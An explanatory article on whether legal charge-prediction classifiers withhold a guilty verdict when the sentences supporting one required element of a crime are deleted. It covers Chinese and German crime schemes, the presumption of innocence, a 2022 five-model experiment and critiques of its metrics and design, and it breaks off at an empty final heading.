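# Do classifiers withhold a guilty verdict when the evidence for one required element is removed?

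## Charges, required elements and the presumption of innocence

In legal judgment prediction, a branch of natural language processing, a program reads a written account of a case and predicts what the court decided. In criminal cases it usually predicts a charge, such as theft or fraud. Researchers normally score these programs by how often they agree with the real court, but a good score doesn't show whether a program reaches its answers in roughly the way the law prescribes. The deletion test, also called element ablation, is one way to check. Researchers take a description that supports a conviction, remove all the text that supports one element the prosecution has to prove, and see whether the program's verdict changes. It should change, because under criminal law a charge fails if any required element is missing.

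### The charge prediction task

An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, describe charge prediction as a form of text classification. The model's only input is a description of the facts, which it handles as a sequence of words. It gives each charge on a fixed list a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one, and predicts the charge with the highest probability. For a description of someone slipping a phone off a shop counter, a model might give theft 0.91 and robbery 0.05, and divide the remaining 0.04 among the other charges.

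A classifier of this kind learns from past cases labelled with the court's decision. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct label slightly more probable when similar words appear again. Training does not require the legal definition of theft, and any wording that regularly appears with the label "theft" can raise the probability of that label.

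A classifier can answer "innocent" only if its developers include that label and supply cases to go with it. For a long time, developers did not do this. CAIL, a widely used collection of Chinese criminal cases, contained no innocent defendants, so An and colleagues added some. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, found the same gap in later systems built on large language models and also added the label. Without it, a model attaches a charge to every input, even where the facts plainly describe self-defence.

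The descriptions are also slanted, because they generally come from written judgments. Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that such texts largely follow the prosecution's version of events, since a case reaches a courtroom only after investigators have found enough to suspect someone. A model trained on these descriptions learns from accounts written to justify a finding of guilt.

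Some recent work puts the question more narrowly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, give the model the facts together with one named charge and ask whether the facts establish that charge, yes or no. The model produces a raw score for each answer, z(1) for "established" and z(0) for "not established", and the verdict depends on the difference between them:

s = z(1) − z(0)

If s is above zero, the model's verdict is that the facts establish the charge. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts this difference into a probability, so s = 0 corresponds to 50% and s = 2 to about 88%. In this version, a "no" concerns only the charge named, and facts that fall short of robbery may still amount to theft.

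### Four elements, or three stages

Criminal codes define each offence by a set of required elements, which are conditions that must all hold before a court can find the charge established. Legal systems classify these elements differently, and two of the schemes appear throughout the research on charge prediction.

The dominant one in China is the four-element theory. According to An and colleagues, nearly all Chinese criminal judges use it to justify their decisions. Its headings are the subject (who committed the act, and whether that person can bear criminal responsibility), the object (the person, thing, interest or social relation that the law protects and the act harmed), the conduct (the harmful behaviour) and the mental state (intent or negligence). The word "object" is easy to misread, because it covers protected interests as well as physical things. For theft, An and colleagues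 fill in the headings like this:

- Subject: a person who has reached the age of criminal responsibility, which for this offence is 16.
- Object: public or private property.
- Conduct: stealing a large amount of property, or stealing repeatedly.
- Mental state: intent, with the purpose of illegally possessing the property.

German law divides criminal liability into three questions, asked in order. *Criminal Law as Science* recounts how lawyers developed this analysis in the early twentieth century. German lawyers apply it to every offence, which *The Promise of German Criminal Law* connects with the idea that criminal law has a general part, containing principles common to all crimes. Japan and South Korea also use the three-question analysis.

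The court first asks whether the act meets the statute's definition of the offence (*Tatbestand*). Zhang and colleagues give an example from Chinese forestry law, where the offence requires at least 10 cubic metres of felled timber. Someone who fells 3 cubic metres has not committed it, however clear the rest of the evidence. If the act does meet the definition, the court considers unlawfulness (*Rechtswidrigkeit*), or whether something justified the act, such as self-defence or necessity. Finally, it considers culpability (*Schuld*), or whether this person can be held responsible. A defendant who was under age, or whose mental illness prevented them from recognising or controlling what they were doing, is not culpable. Jeong and Lee describe the order as a series of exits. A defendant who succeeds at an early stage is acquitted, and the court does not consider the later questions.

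The two schemes often reach the same verdict for different reasons. A fifteen-year-old who steals a bicycle lacks the subject element of theft under the Chinese scheme. Under the German scheme, the same defendant has committed the offence and acted unlawfully, but is acquitted for lack of culpability. The four-element theory places intent in the mental state, while the three-stage scheme places it in the offence stage, which Jeong and Lee note has an objective and a subjective side. Self-defence has its own stage in the German analysis but is not one of the four Chinese elements.

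Sources on charge prediction disagree about which scheme China follows. An and colleagues treat the four elements as the country's governing theory, while Zhang and colleagues list China with Germany and Japan as countries whose courts apply the three stages. Sun's *The Theory of Legal Structure of Crime of China*, a doctoral thesis at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, reports a lively debate between Chinese scholars who favour each scheme. In the Japanese summary of the thesis, *中国の犯罪体系*, Sun writes that Chinese criminal theory began under German and Japanese influence, then took the four elements from a Soviet model, and later turned back towards Germany and Japan. The four-element theory remains the prevailing view. Sun adds that the two camps often talk past each other because they give different meanings to words such as "unlawfulness" and "responsibility".

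In a test that deletes evidence, the choice of scheme affects how researchers sort the sentences but not the rule that determines the expected answer.

### One missing element defeats the charge

Under the four-element theory a court may convict only if all four elements are present. The rule is conjunctive, in the logician's sense that its conditions are joined by "and":

guilty = subject AND object AND conduct AND mental state

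Strong evidence for one element cannot make up for missing evidence for another. Ten witnesses who saw someone take a car do not help to prove that the person meant to keep it. A scoring system that adds up points could allow this trade-off. If each of four elements were worth 25 points and the pass mark were 60, any three would be enough to convict. Like the legal rule, the three-stage scheme does not allow the trade-off, because a defendant who prevails at any one stage goes free.

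An and colleagues illustrate the rule with two passengers, A and B, sitting next to each other on a bus. Just before B gets off, B's wallet slips out of a pocket. A picks it up and gets off as quickly as possible to return it, but cannot find B. B notices the loss and calls the police, who arrest A on suspicion of theft.

Three of the four elements of theft are present in this example. A is a person who can bear criminal responsibility, which An and colleagues assume because the description gives no age. The wallet is private property, so the object is present. A picked up somebody else's wallet and left the bus with it, which An and colleagues count as the conduct. Theft requires a large amount or repeated stealing, and the description doesn't say how much money was in the wallet, but the example is meant to isolate the last element, the purpose of illegal possession. A wanted to return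 the wallet, so this purpose is missing and A is innocent.

The case is instructive because it differs so little from a guilty one. A thief on the same bus would have picked up the same wallet and hurried off through the same door. Only the passage about A's purpose would distinguish the two descriptions. Most of their words would be identical, including those that readers most readily associate with theft: the wallet, the loss, the call to the police and the arrest.

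### Who loses when proof is missing

The description of A includes the reason A is innocent. Suppose the passage about returning the wallet were removed, and nothing else in the file proved what A meant to do with it. A could then be a thief or a helpful stranger. The rules of criminal procedure settle such cases by fixing in advance which side loses when proof is missing.

Under the presumption of innocence, a court must treat a defendant as innocent until the prosecution has proved guilt, so "not guilty" is the default verdict. The presumption sets a condition for conviction, and a judge can follow it without believing that most defendants are innocent. An and colleagues apply it to software, requiring a model to assume innocence unless the facts meet the sufficient requirements for a charge.

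Article 51 of the *Criminal Procedure Law of China* (2018), in China Justice Observer's English text, places the burden of proof on the public prosecutors, or on the private prosecutor where a private person brings the case. The defendant does not have to prove anything about the wallet. Under Article 55, proof is sufficient when there is evidence for each fact on which the conviction rests, the court has confirmed by the proper procedure that the evidence is authentic, and the evidence as a whole proves the facts beyond reasonable doubt. The first condition is the closest the procedural law comes to the conjunctive rule, because a file with abundant evidence on three elements and none on the fourth does not meet it.

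When a judge has weighed everything and still cannot decide, the maxim *in dubio pro reo* ("when in doubt, for the accused") applies. Wang and colleagues use it in charge prediction, resolving doubt in the defendant's favour where the available facts do not establish a charge.

Article 12 of China's Criminal Procedure Law provides that nobody is guilty until a people's court has given judgment according to law. Lawmakers are considering a draft amendment that would make the law more explicit by adding the sentence "presumption of guilt is prohibited", as 孙, 李 and 刘 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *禁止有罪推定、完善人身强制措施……刑事诉讼法拟作这些修改*. Peng Xinlin, a law professor at Beijing Normal University whom they interviewed, connected the change with several established principles, including the Chinese counterpart of *in dubio pro reo*, which holds that a doubtful crime is no crime. The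 55-article draft went to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for a first reading on 2 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026).

The United States Supreme Court held in 1987 that the prosecution must prove each element of the offence, but that a state may require the defendant to prove self-defence. In English law, the defence generally has to bring some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A lack of proof of intent therefore leads to an acquittal, but a file's silence on self-defence ordinarily does not. This is a reason to aim a deletion test at the elements of the offence, since nobody would expect a model to acquit merely because a description failed to rule out an attack by the victim.

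### Two verdicts and no third

A court can find a person not guilty because it is satisfied that they did not do it, or because the prosecution did not prove that they did. Chinese law distinguishes these in the reasons for a judgment. Under Article 200, the court finds the defendant guilty if the facts are clear and the evidence is sufficient, and not guilty if the defendant is innocent in law or the evidence is insufficient. The passenger who tried to return the wallet and the passenger whose purpose nobody could prove would both be found not guilty, but on different grounds.

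In *Bok v. the Netherlands* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights recounts an acquittal for lack of proof. A Dutch regional court had convicted a man of various charges in a drugs and firearms case and sentenced him to eighteen months in prison. In 1998 the Court of Appeal in The Hague quashed the judgment and acquitted him of everything because the charges had not been "lawfully and convincingly proven". It did not need to find that he was innocent in fact. Scotland long allowed juries to choose "not proven" as well as "not guilty", but both verdicts acquitted the accused.

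Some legal decisions depend on whether a person is innocent in fact, which is tested separately from guilt. Under the British compensation scheme, a person whose conviction has been reversed receives money only if a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that they did not commit the offence. A judgment published by the National Archives concerns a Mr Hallam, who spent seven years and seven months in prison before his conviction was quashed. The Secretary of State refused him compensation on the ground that the new evidence did not meet that test, although he remained not guilty in law.

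If judges have doubts about the evidence, Chinese law lets them postpone the decision by adjourning to verify it. Prosecutors can also ask for time to investigate further, and they get one month. The trial itself has time limits, and after deliberating, the judges must choose one of the judgments in Article 200. A charge prediction model has to answer from a single description. Its possible outputs are the individual charges and perhaps "innocent", with no option to indicate that more information is needed.

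## The 2022 experiment that deleted one element at a time

In 2022 An and colleagues at Peking University ran a deletion test on five charge prediction models. Their paper, presented that December at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing, sets out three requirements for a trustworthy model and describes an experiment for each. One experiment tests whether a model can tell which sentences concern which element, and another whether it changes the charge when the researchers add a weapon to the story. The deletion test checks whether a model follows the presumption of innocence.

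All five models predate today's large language models, and none can explain its answer. Later researchers also withheld decisive facts but counted the answers differently, because the 2022 score does not measure how often a model acquitted anyone.

### Where the innocent cases came from

An and colleagues added innocent defendants to *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 2,676,075 criminal cases from the website where China's Supreme People's Court publishes judgments. Each case has one defendant and is labelled from a list of 202 charges. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, put the acquittal rate in Chinese public prosecutions at below 0.1% since 2010.

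An and colleagues therefore looked at cases that never reached trial. Chinese prosecutors review each case first and can decide not to bring it, and they publish many of these decisions online. Most of the suspects in them are not innocent in the ordinary sense. Lu and colleagues, who later built a dataset partly from the same website, describe three kinds of decision:

- Insufficient evidence. A county livestock official certified a nephew's sheep farm for a 100,000-yuan subsidy although the farm did not qualify. After two further rounds of investigation, prosecutors dropped the case because they could not prove that the official meant to take the money.
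- No crime in law. A village officer falsified compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. Prosecutors decided that the conduct fell under a provision with a threshold of 60,000 yuan, so it was not an offence.
- Guilt without punishment. A driver caused a fatal accident, surrendered to the police, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Prosecutors considered the driver guilty but waived punishment.

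An and colleagues also found cases that prosecutors had closed because the suspect had died. Two law graduate students read each decision and kept only those in which the defendant was truly innocent, which left 462 cases.

The paper does not explain how the students handled decisions made because the evidence was insufficient, which are the closest real equivalent of a description with one element deleted. If the students left these out, the models learned the label "innocent" from people shown to be innocent and were then tested on descriptions that merely lacked proof of guilt.

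An and colleagues split the 462 cases 5:3:2 into training, validation and test sets of about 231, 139 and 92 cases. The whole of CAIL2018 has about 5,800 times as many cases.

### Labelling the sentences

Before deleting an element, An and colleagues had to identify the sentences that described it. This labelling is slow and requires legal training, so they limited it to 685 cases on seven charges that are hard to tell apart in practice: traffic accident, negligent homicide, robbery, forcible seizure, corruption, misappropriation of funds and misappropriation of public funds. Theft, the charge in their example of the wallet on the bus, is not one of the seven.

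Two law graduate students marked each sentence with the elements it concerned, or with "none". A sentence could have several labels. An invented robbery case shows how this works:

1. Zhao is 29 and has no job. (subject)
2. Zhao needed money and decided to rob a shop. (mental state)
3. Zhao threatened the shopkeeper with a knife and took 2,000 yuan. (conduct, object)
4. The police arrested Zhao two days later. (none)

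The students' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the students agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. If chance produced agreement on half the labels, for example, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that they agreed on 82% of them. The students disagreed about a fair number of sentences, so some deletions probably left in a sentence that another lawyer would have removed.

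The elements also take up different amounts of text. Across the 685 cases, the students attached the subject label to 805 sentences (1.2 per case), the object label to 1,110 (1.6), the mental state label to 1,161 (1.7) and the conduct label to 2,254 (3.3). Another 6.7 sentences per case concerned no element.

### Deleting an element

For each of the four elements, An and colleagues removed every sentence with that label from each case and ran the models on what remained. In the invented robbery, deleting the subject removes only the sentence about Zhao's age and job. Deleting the conduct also removes the object, because the threat and the money are both in the third sentence.

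An and colleagues expected "innocent" every time. Lawyers could dispute this for some descriptions. Without the second sentence, for instance, the knife and the stolen money still suggest what Zhao intended.

The five models came from different stages in the development of language processing:

- BiLSTM processes the words in both directions and gives some of them more weight than others.
- TopJudge uses a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. It predicts the law article and the prison term along with the charge.
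- FewShot predicts ten legal attributes of a case as well as the charge. Its designers wanted to separate similar charges and to help with charges that have few examples.
- BERT is a general language model that learned from large amounts of text before its training on charges.
- Lawformer is a language model for long documents that learned from a large collection of Chinese legal cases.

An and colleagues trained the models to predict charges and measured their accuracy on complete descriptions. They then compared each model's predictions before and after a deletion. The last four columns of the table give the share of cases in which the predicted charge stayed the same.

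| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Subject deleted | Mental state deleted | Object deleted | Conduct deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 82.4% | 0.844 | 0.777 | 0.693 | 0.572 |
| TopJudge | 82.7% | 0.772 | 0.666 | 0.644 | 0.574 |
| FewShot | 82.9% | 0.826 | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.619 |
| BERT | 90.4% | 0.920 | 0.866 | 0.826 | 0.704 |
| Lawformer | 91.0% | 0.924 | 0.880 | 0.841 | 0.712 |

A model that followed the rule perfectly would score zero in all four columns. The lowest score in the table is 0.572, so every model kept its original charge in more than half the cases, whichever element was removed. Lawformer kept it in about 92% of cases when the subject was removed and 71% when the conduct was removed.

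### Accuracy and the deletion scores

Lawformer was the most accurate model on complete descriptions and also the one that most often kept its charge after a deletion. BERT came second on both measures. Keeping the same answer after a deletion is an advantage in many other classification tasks. For example, a program that sorts news articles by topic should still recognise a football report after losing a sentence. A model that can identify robbery from a few scattered details will also do well on ordinary cases, but the same ability lowers its score on the deletion test. With only five models, the link between accuracy and keeping the charge could also come from something else that BERT and Lawformer share, such as their earlier training on large collections of text.

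Lawformer's accuracy of 91.0% measures agreement with the court's decisions, while its score of 0.924 without the subject measures agreement with the model's own earlier answers. A model that wrongly predicted corruption both before and after the deletion would therefore count as having kept its charge.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model handles acquittals, because so few cases are innocent. Xiao and colleagues had already reported a similar problem with rare charges. One of their baseline models predicted 97.6% of charges correctly, but the share of cases it found for each charge averaged only 21.4%. Their test set had 965,219 cases. In a set of that size, convicting all 92 innocent defendants would lower a model's accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

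According to the paper, the 685 labelled cases are a subset of CAIL, but it doesn't specify whether the models were trained on them. If they were, some verdicts could have stayed the same after a deletion because the models had memorised the complete cases.

### Which deletions changed the charge most

In all five models, deleting the subject changed the fewest charges. Deleting the mental state changed more, deleting the object more still, and deleting the conduct the most.

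The amount of text removed may be part of the reason. Deleting the subject removes little more than one sentence per case, while deleting the conduct removes more than three. An and colleagues did not delete equal amounts of irrelevant text for comparison, so their scores can't be used to distinguish the effect of losing an element from the effect of losing words. Wang and colleagues later added such a control, using shortened descriptions that still contained enough to establish the charge.

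However, length cannot explain the whole order. The students marked slightly fewer sentences for the object than for the mental state, yet deleting the object changed more charges in every model. The object sentences probably carry more information about which charge applies, since they may specify whether the defendant took public money or injured a person, while descriptions of intent may be more alike across charges.

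FewShot offers a small check on the role of built-in legal knowledge. An and colleagues point out that its attributes do not cover the subject. Even so, deleting the subject changed FewShot's answer in 17.4% of cases, slightly more than the 15.6% for BiLSTM. The attributes had no clear effect in either direction.

### How close the models came to acquitting

Removing an element did raise the probability that Lawformer gave to "innocent". An and colleagues plot this rise but give no numbers for it, and they describe it as too small to satisfy the presumption of innocence.

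The probability of "innocent" can rise many times over without changing the verdict. Suppose a model gives robbery a probability of 0.97 and "innocent" 0.001 for a complete description. After a deletion, it gives robbery 0.88 and "innocent" 0.04. The probability of "innocent" is now forty times as high, but the model still predicts robbery.

The probability Lawformer assigned to the original charge changed noticeably when the conduct was deleted, but little after the other deletions. In most of those cases it stayed above 80%, which left less than 20% for "innocent" and all other charges combined. A slightly lower threshold for acquittal would not have changed these verdicts.

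An and colleagues present the charge-level results only as curves. Their appendix plots the distribution of confidence in the original charge before and after each deletion, for all seven charges, five models and four elements. They say the other models' results are similar to Lawformer's. FewShot's curves run from about −5 to 15, so they must show raw scores, and the 80% figure cannot apply to them.

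The appendix does not report how often a model kept each charge. Lawformer's score of 0.712 without the conduct is an average over all seven charges, so the rate for robbery could be quite different from the rate for corruption. The amount of deleted text also differed by charge. Robbery cases averaged 4.4 conduct sentences, and traffic accident cases averaged 2.6.

### What the same-charge rate leaves out

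After a deletion, a model can keep the original charge, switch to another charge or predict "innocent". An and colleagues report only how often it kept the charge. This is the same-charge rate:

same-charge rate = cases with the original charge / all cases

The presumption of innocence concerns a different quantity, the acquittal rate:

acquittal rate = cases with "innocent" / all cases

A model that changes its answer from robbery to forcible seizure still returns a guilty verdict, but its same-charge rate falls, which looks like an improvement. The following invented results, for 100 shortened descriptions, show how many guilty verdicts the same-charge rate can miss.

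| Model | Original charge | Another charge | Innocent | Same-charge rate | Acquittal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Q | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0.70 | 30% |
| R | 60 | 38 | 2 | 0.60 | 2% |

P and Q have the same score, although P never acquits and Q acquits 30 defendants. R has the best score because it changes its answer most often, but it convicts 98 defendants, compared with Q's 70.

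This limits how well the real results can rank the models. An and colleagues call TopJudge the best performer when the subject is missing because it kept its charge least often, in 77.2% of cases. The other 22.8% could include many acquittals or none. TopJudge may have just been more likely than Lawformer to replace one charge with another.

The choice of charges makes such switches quite likely. An and colleagues picked the seven because lawyers find them easy to confuse, and some differ in only one element. A weapon can turn forcible seizure into robbery, and an accident away from a public road can be negligent homicide instead of a traffic offence. A robbery description with the conduct deleted may therefore resemble forcible seizure at least as much as it resembles an innocent act.

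The score does set an upper limit on acquittals, because a model that first predicted a charge and later acquitted must have changed its answer. For Lawformer, the limit is 7.6% without the subject, 12.0% without the mental state, 15.9% without the object and 28.8% without the conduct. The highest limit for any model is 42.8%, for BiLSTM without the conduct. These limits assume that the model did not already predict "innocent" for the complete description. Such predictions should be rare in cases that ended in conviction.

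The main finding therefore holds despite the problem with the score. Even if every changed answer had been an acquittal, all five models would still have convicted in most cases, whichever element was deleted. Any switches from one charge to another would mean that they acquitted even less often.

Later researchers counted convictions directly. Jeong and Lee use the false guilty rate (FGR), the share of not-guilty cases that a model classifies as guilty. If "innocent" is the correct answer for every case in the invented table, the FGR would be 100% for P, 70% for Q and 98% for R. Wang and colleagues also report the FGR, but they ask about only one named charge, so their models can't switch to a second one. They also report the false not-guilty rate (FNR), the share of guilty cases that a model classifies as not guilty, because a model that acquitted everyone would have a perfect FGR.

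## Is "not guilty" the right answer when an element is deleted?

An and colleagues counted a model as wrong whenever it kept a charge after losing the sentences about one element. Put together, their reasoning has four steps:

1. A court may convict only if every element of the charge is present.
2. Deleting every sentence about one element leaves that element without support.
3. A court must acquit if an element has no support.
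4. A model that still predicts the charge is therefore wrong.

The legal rules in this argument are fairly secure, although they prove slightly less than An and colleagues wanted. The claim about deletion is weaker because it assumes that removing sentences about an element also removes the proof of it. In some descriptions, the remaining sentences still prove the element.

### One failed charge can leave another

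A missing element defeats only the charge it belongs to, but An and colleagues expected the answer "innocent", which means that no charge applies.

Some charges overlap, so a defendant can escape one and still be guilty of another. Corruption, one of the seven charges in the 2022 test, requires the offender to be a state functionary. Without proof of that status, taking the same money may still be embezzlement by company personnel. In the case of the village officer whose falsified records fell short of a 60,000-yuan threshold, Lu and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the officer as a state functionary and recommended prosecution for corruption, which has a threshold of 30,000 yuan. The prosecutors decided that the officer's work did not confer this status and applied the company offence, which has the 60,000-yuan threshold. If the records had been worth 70,000 yuan,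 the officer would not have been cleared, but the charge would have been the company offence instead of corruption.

Some of the models that switched charges in 2022 may therefore have been legally correct, even though they did not acquit. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about one named charge.

### Denied, unsupported and inferable elements

Consider an invented theft:

1. Chen, who is 34, boarded the number 12 bus on a rainy morning.
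2. Lin was in the next seat with an open handbag.
3. When Lin looked away, Chen slipped a purse out of the bag and hid it inside a coat.
4. Chen got off at the next stop with Lin's purse, which held 6,000 yuan.
5. Chen wanted the money to pay off a debt.

Only the last sentence states Chen's purpose. If researchers delete it, a court could still convict, because people who secretly take a stranger's purse and hide it generally mean to keep it, and nothing in the description suggests another explanation. "Guilty" would be the right answer, but the deletion test would count it as an error.

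The test works as intended only if the remaining facts no longer support the element. There are three situations to keep apart:

| Chen's purpose | What the description contains | Correct answer on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | Chen picked up the purse to give it back to Lin | Not established |
| Unsupported | Chen got off the bus with Lin's purse, and nothing shows why | Not established |
| Unmentioned but inferable | Chen slipped the purse out of the bag and hid it | Established |

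An and colleagues' example of the wallet on the bus belongs in the first row because the passenger tried to return it. In the experiment, however, they deleted statements about intent without adding an innocent explanation. The edited description could belong in either of the other rows, depending on what else it includes.

Later researchers explicitly allow for inference. Jeong and Lee use a program that sorts the facts under four headings before judging them. The heading for mental state includes elements "inferred from the context, rather than just explicit intent". Without such inference, a defendant who never announced a plan could escape most charges of intentional crime.

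A model can also infer too much, as in the case of the livestock official who certified a nephew's sheep farm for a subsidy. According to Lu and colleagues, the official had organised the application and led the verification. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the seven models they tested, treated this pattern as conclusive proof of intent and recommended prosecution. The prosecutors had the same evidence but also gave weight to the official's denial and to the fact that the official had never held or controlled the money. The only direct evidence on a related bribery allegation was the alleged briber's statement. The prosecutors found that intent remained open to reasonable doubt.

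Deciding whether intent can still be inferred therefore requires a legal judgement about all the remaining facts. Sentence labels are a poor substitute for that judgement, partly because one sentence can concern several elements. In the purse case, the third sentence describes the conduct and also reveals the intent. If the annotators label it only as conduct, it stays in the text when researchers delete the mental-state sentences, and Chen is still guilty. If the annotators give it both labels, the researchers delete it, and the description loses most of the act along with the intent. An acquittal is then easier to defend, but the test no longer isolates the mental state.

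### A defendant whose age is not stated

The subject element includes the defendant's age, which is harder to infer from conduct. China Daily's *Rules regulate juveniles' liability* (2026) puts the age of criminal responsibility in China at 16 in general, with liability from 14 for serious violent offences. It also describes new rules for handling cases involving suspects aged 12 to 14. A description that omits the age may therefore lack a fact that a conviction requires. Without the words "who is 34", nothing in the purse case shows that Chen is old enough to be guilty of theft.

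Other descriptions reveal the age indirectly. An and colleagues give an example of a conduct sentence from a misappropriation case, in which a person uses their job at a company to keep 131,000 yuan of its money. This sentence very probably describes an adult, and it remains even if researchers delete the defendant's personal details.

There is no such clue about Chen. A reader could assume that Chen is an adult because most defendants are, but other defendants' ages are not evidence about Chen in the way that hiding the purse is evidence of Chen's intent. Likewise, most defendants who reach trial are guilty, but a court cannot convict anyone on that basis.

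The wallet example does not state the passenger's age. Under the deletion test's standard, that omission would be another reason to acquit, but An and colleagues count the subject element as present.

In the 2022 results, the models kept the charge most often when the subject was missing, but the expected answer is also most open to dispute in those cases. It is easier to defend when the conduct is missing, because a court has little from which to infer the harmful act once it is deleted. All five models still kept the charge in more than half of the cases with the conduct deleted.

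### What happens when proof is missing

Articles 55 and 200 of China's Criminal Procedure Law support the step from an unproved element to an acquittal. The separate rules for death penalty cases, in CECC's *Rules Concerning Questions About Examining and Judging Evidence in Death Penalty Cases*, also require evidence for every fact behind a conviction. (CECC is the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a body of the United States government.)

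Weak cases can also end without a verdict. Before trial, prosecutors may send a case back for further investigation at most twice, according to the text of the Criminal Procedure Law published by China Daily (2018). If they still consider the evidence insufficient after the second round, they must drop the case. Under a Sichuan rule described in CECC's *Sichuan Provincial Government Issues New Rule Excluding Illegally Obtained Evidence*, a trial court with insufficient evidence before it must either acquit on that ground or let prosecutors withdraw the indictment.

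Practice can be less favourable to defendants than the law. Dui Hua, an American human rights organisation, describes an unspoken rule that lets prosecutors withdraw indictments to avoid acquittals, or work with judges to give lighter punishments when the evidence is weak. A lighter punishment still requires a conviction, which departs from the law that the deletion test assumes. A withdrawn indictment does not conflict with the test in the same way, because "innocent" is the closest option for a classifier that can choose only between charges and "innocent".

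### Silence in a court's own summary

A more basic objection is that a gap in a description may not mean that proof is missing. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) divides a trial into two tasks. The judge first decides from the evidence what happened, then applies the law to those facts. Most charge prediction models receive facts the judge has already accepted, which usually become final only with the judgment, so the models perform only the second task.

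The judge resolves doubts about the evidence during fact-finding, before the summary is written. A summary may omit the defendant's age because the judge saw an identity card and thought the point too obvious to include. Even if the summary mainly reflects the prosecution's account, as Jeong and Lee argue, its author had no reason to include every undisputed detail.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the judge's findings help models predict rulings, although their 657 cases were civil. On average, their four general-purpose models predicted 50.5% of the rulings correctly from the judge's facts and 46.7% from only the evidence that the parties had submitted. This modest gap suggests that a list of evidence and a judge's account of it are different kinds of input.

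Official descriptions can also omit facts that mattered to the decision. While building their dataset, Lu and colleagues found that a small fraction of prosecutors' documents had factual sections too brief to support the decision, so two legal experts added the minimum necessary detail. A model that read the original sections strictly would have disagreed with the prosecutors only because the sections left out too much.

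The objection is weaker when the description is meant to be the complete record. A defence lawyer might want to know whether the evidence collected so far would support a conviction, and then a model should detect that nothing proves intent. Researchers can instruct a language model to rely only on the facts given. The five models from 2022 took no instructions, and they were trained on summaries of convictions, in which a missing fact had usually been left out for a harmless reason such as brevity.

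### Deletions of different sizes

The 2022 deletions also differ in length, which is a separate problem. Averaged over the five models, the share of changed charges per deleted sentence is about 12 percentage points for the subject, 12 for the mental state, 16 for the object and 11 for the conduct.

These figures are surprisingly close, roughly as expected if the models' confidence fell with each sentence removed, whatever it contained. The 2022 results are therefore weak evidence that models rely more on conduct than on the subject. The similarity does not prove that content made no difference, since the sentences about each element also differ in wording and position.

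An and colleagues had the material for a direct check in the many sentences that concerned no element. For each deletion, they could have removed the same amount of this irrelevant text from another copy of the case and compared the results:

effect of the element = charges changed after deleting the element − charges changed after deleting equally long irrelevant text

If deleting the conduct changed 36% of charges and deleting irrelevant text of the same length changed 30%, only 6 percentage points of the effect would be due to the conduct itself.

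The missing control does not weaken the finding that the models usually kept the charge. If shortening the text causes some of the changes by itself, the missing elements have even less effect than the scores suggest.

### Texts unlike those in the training data

A robbery description that leaves out the robbery is also strange, and a model may respond to that strangeness. Researchers who study explanations of AI predictions have a similar problem. They remove parts of an input and observe how the prediction changes to find out which parts matter. But the reduced inputs are unlike the examples the model learned from, which distorts the results. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*.

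Sridhar and colleagues give the example of a brain scan classifier that correctly detected a tumour in the complete image. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The errors favoured one class, and in their experience this bias was closely linked to the share of the input they removed. They also tested a language model on medical exam questions, replacing some of the words with a placeholder.

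They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after the removal. For each class, with p as its share of predictions before and q as its share after, they calculate q × ln(q/p) and add up the results. Suppose a model calls 50% of complete scans healthy and 80% of masked scans healthy. The bias is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A bias of 0 means that the shares stayed the same.

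The measure assumes that removing parts of an input should leave the overall shares unchanged, but in the deletion test the correct answer is supposed to change. A perfect model would convict everyone on the complete descriptions and nobody on the shortened ones. Since p for "innocent" would then be 0, the formula would give this perfect model an infinite bias.

The usual remedies are also hard to apply to charge prediction. One is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which researchers retrain the model on inputs with parts missing so that such inputs become familiar. They would need a label for each shortened description. Keeping the label "robbery" would teach the model to convict without proof, while changing it to "innocent" would train the model to pass the test, perhaps by recognising short texts.

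Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation and leaves the original model unchanged. They adjust the model's output scores so that its prediction for a reduced input matches its prediction for the complete one. This would help with the brain scans, where the tumour is still present, but in charge prediction it would suppress the change of verdict that the test is designed to detect.

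Deleting sentences is probably a milder intervention than blacking out parts of an image, because a text with fewer sentences is still an ordinary text, without visible holes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that pixels cannot simply be removed from an image, so researchers black them out. They show that models based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, can handle missing parts of an image more naturally. A shortened text may still have unusual content, however, and An and colleagues' scores cannot show whether a model is reacting to odd input or judging the proof.

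Lawyers could help establish the right answers. They would receive a mix of shortened and complete descriptions, without being told which were which, and decide whether each established the charge. If most lawyers still convicted Chen after the sentence about the debt was deleted, a model should not lose marks for doing the same. Neither An and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a test.

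### Four levels of evidence

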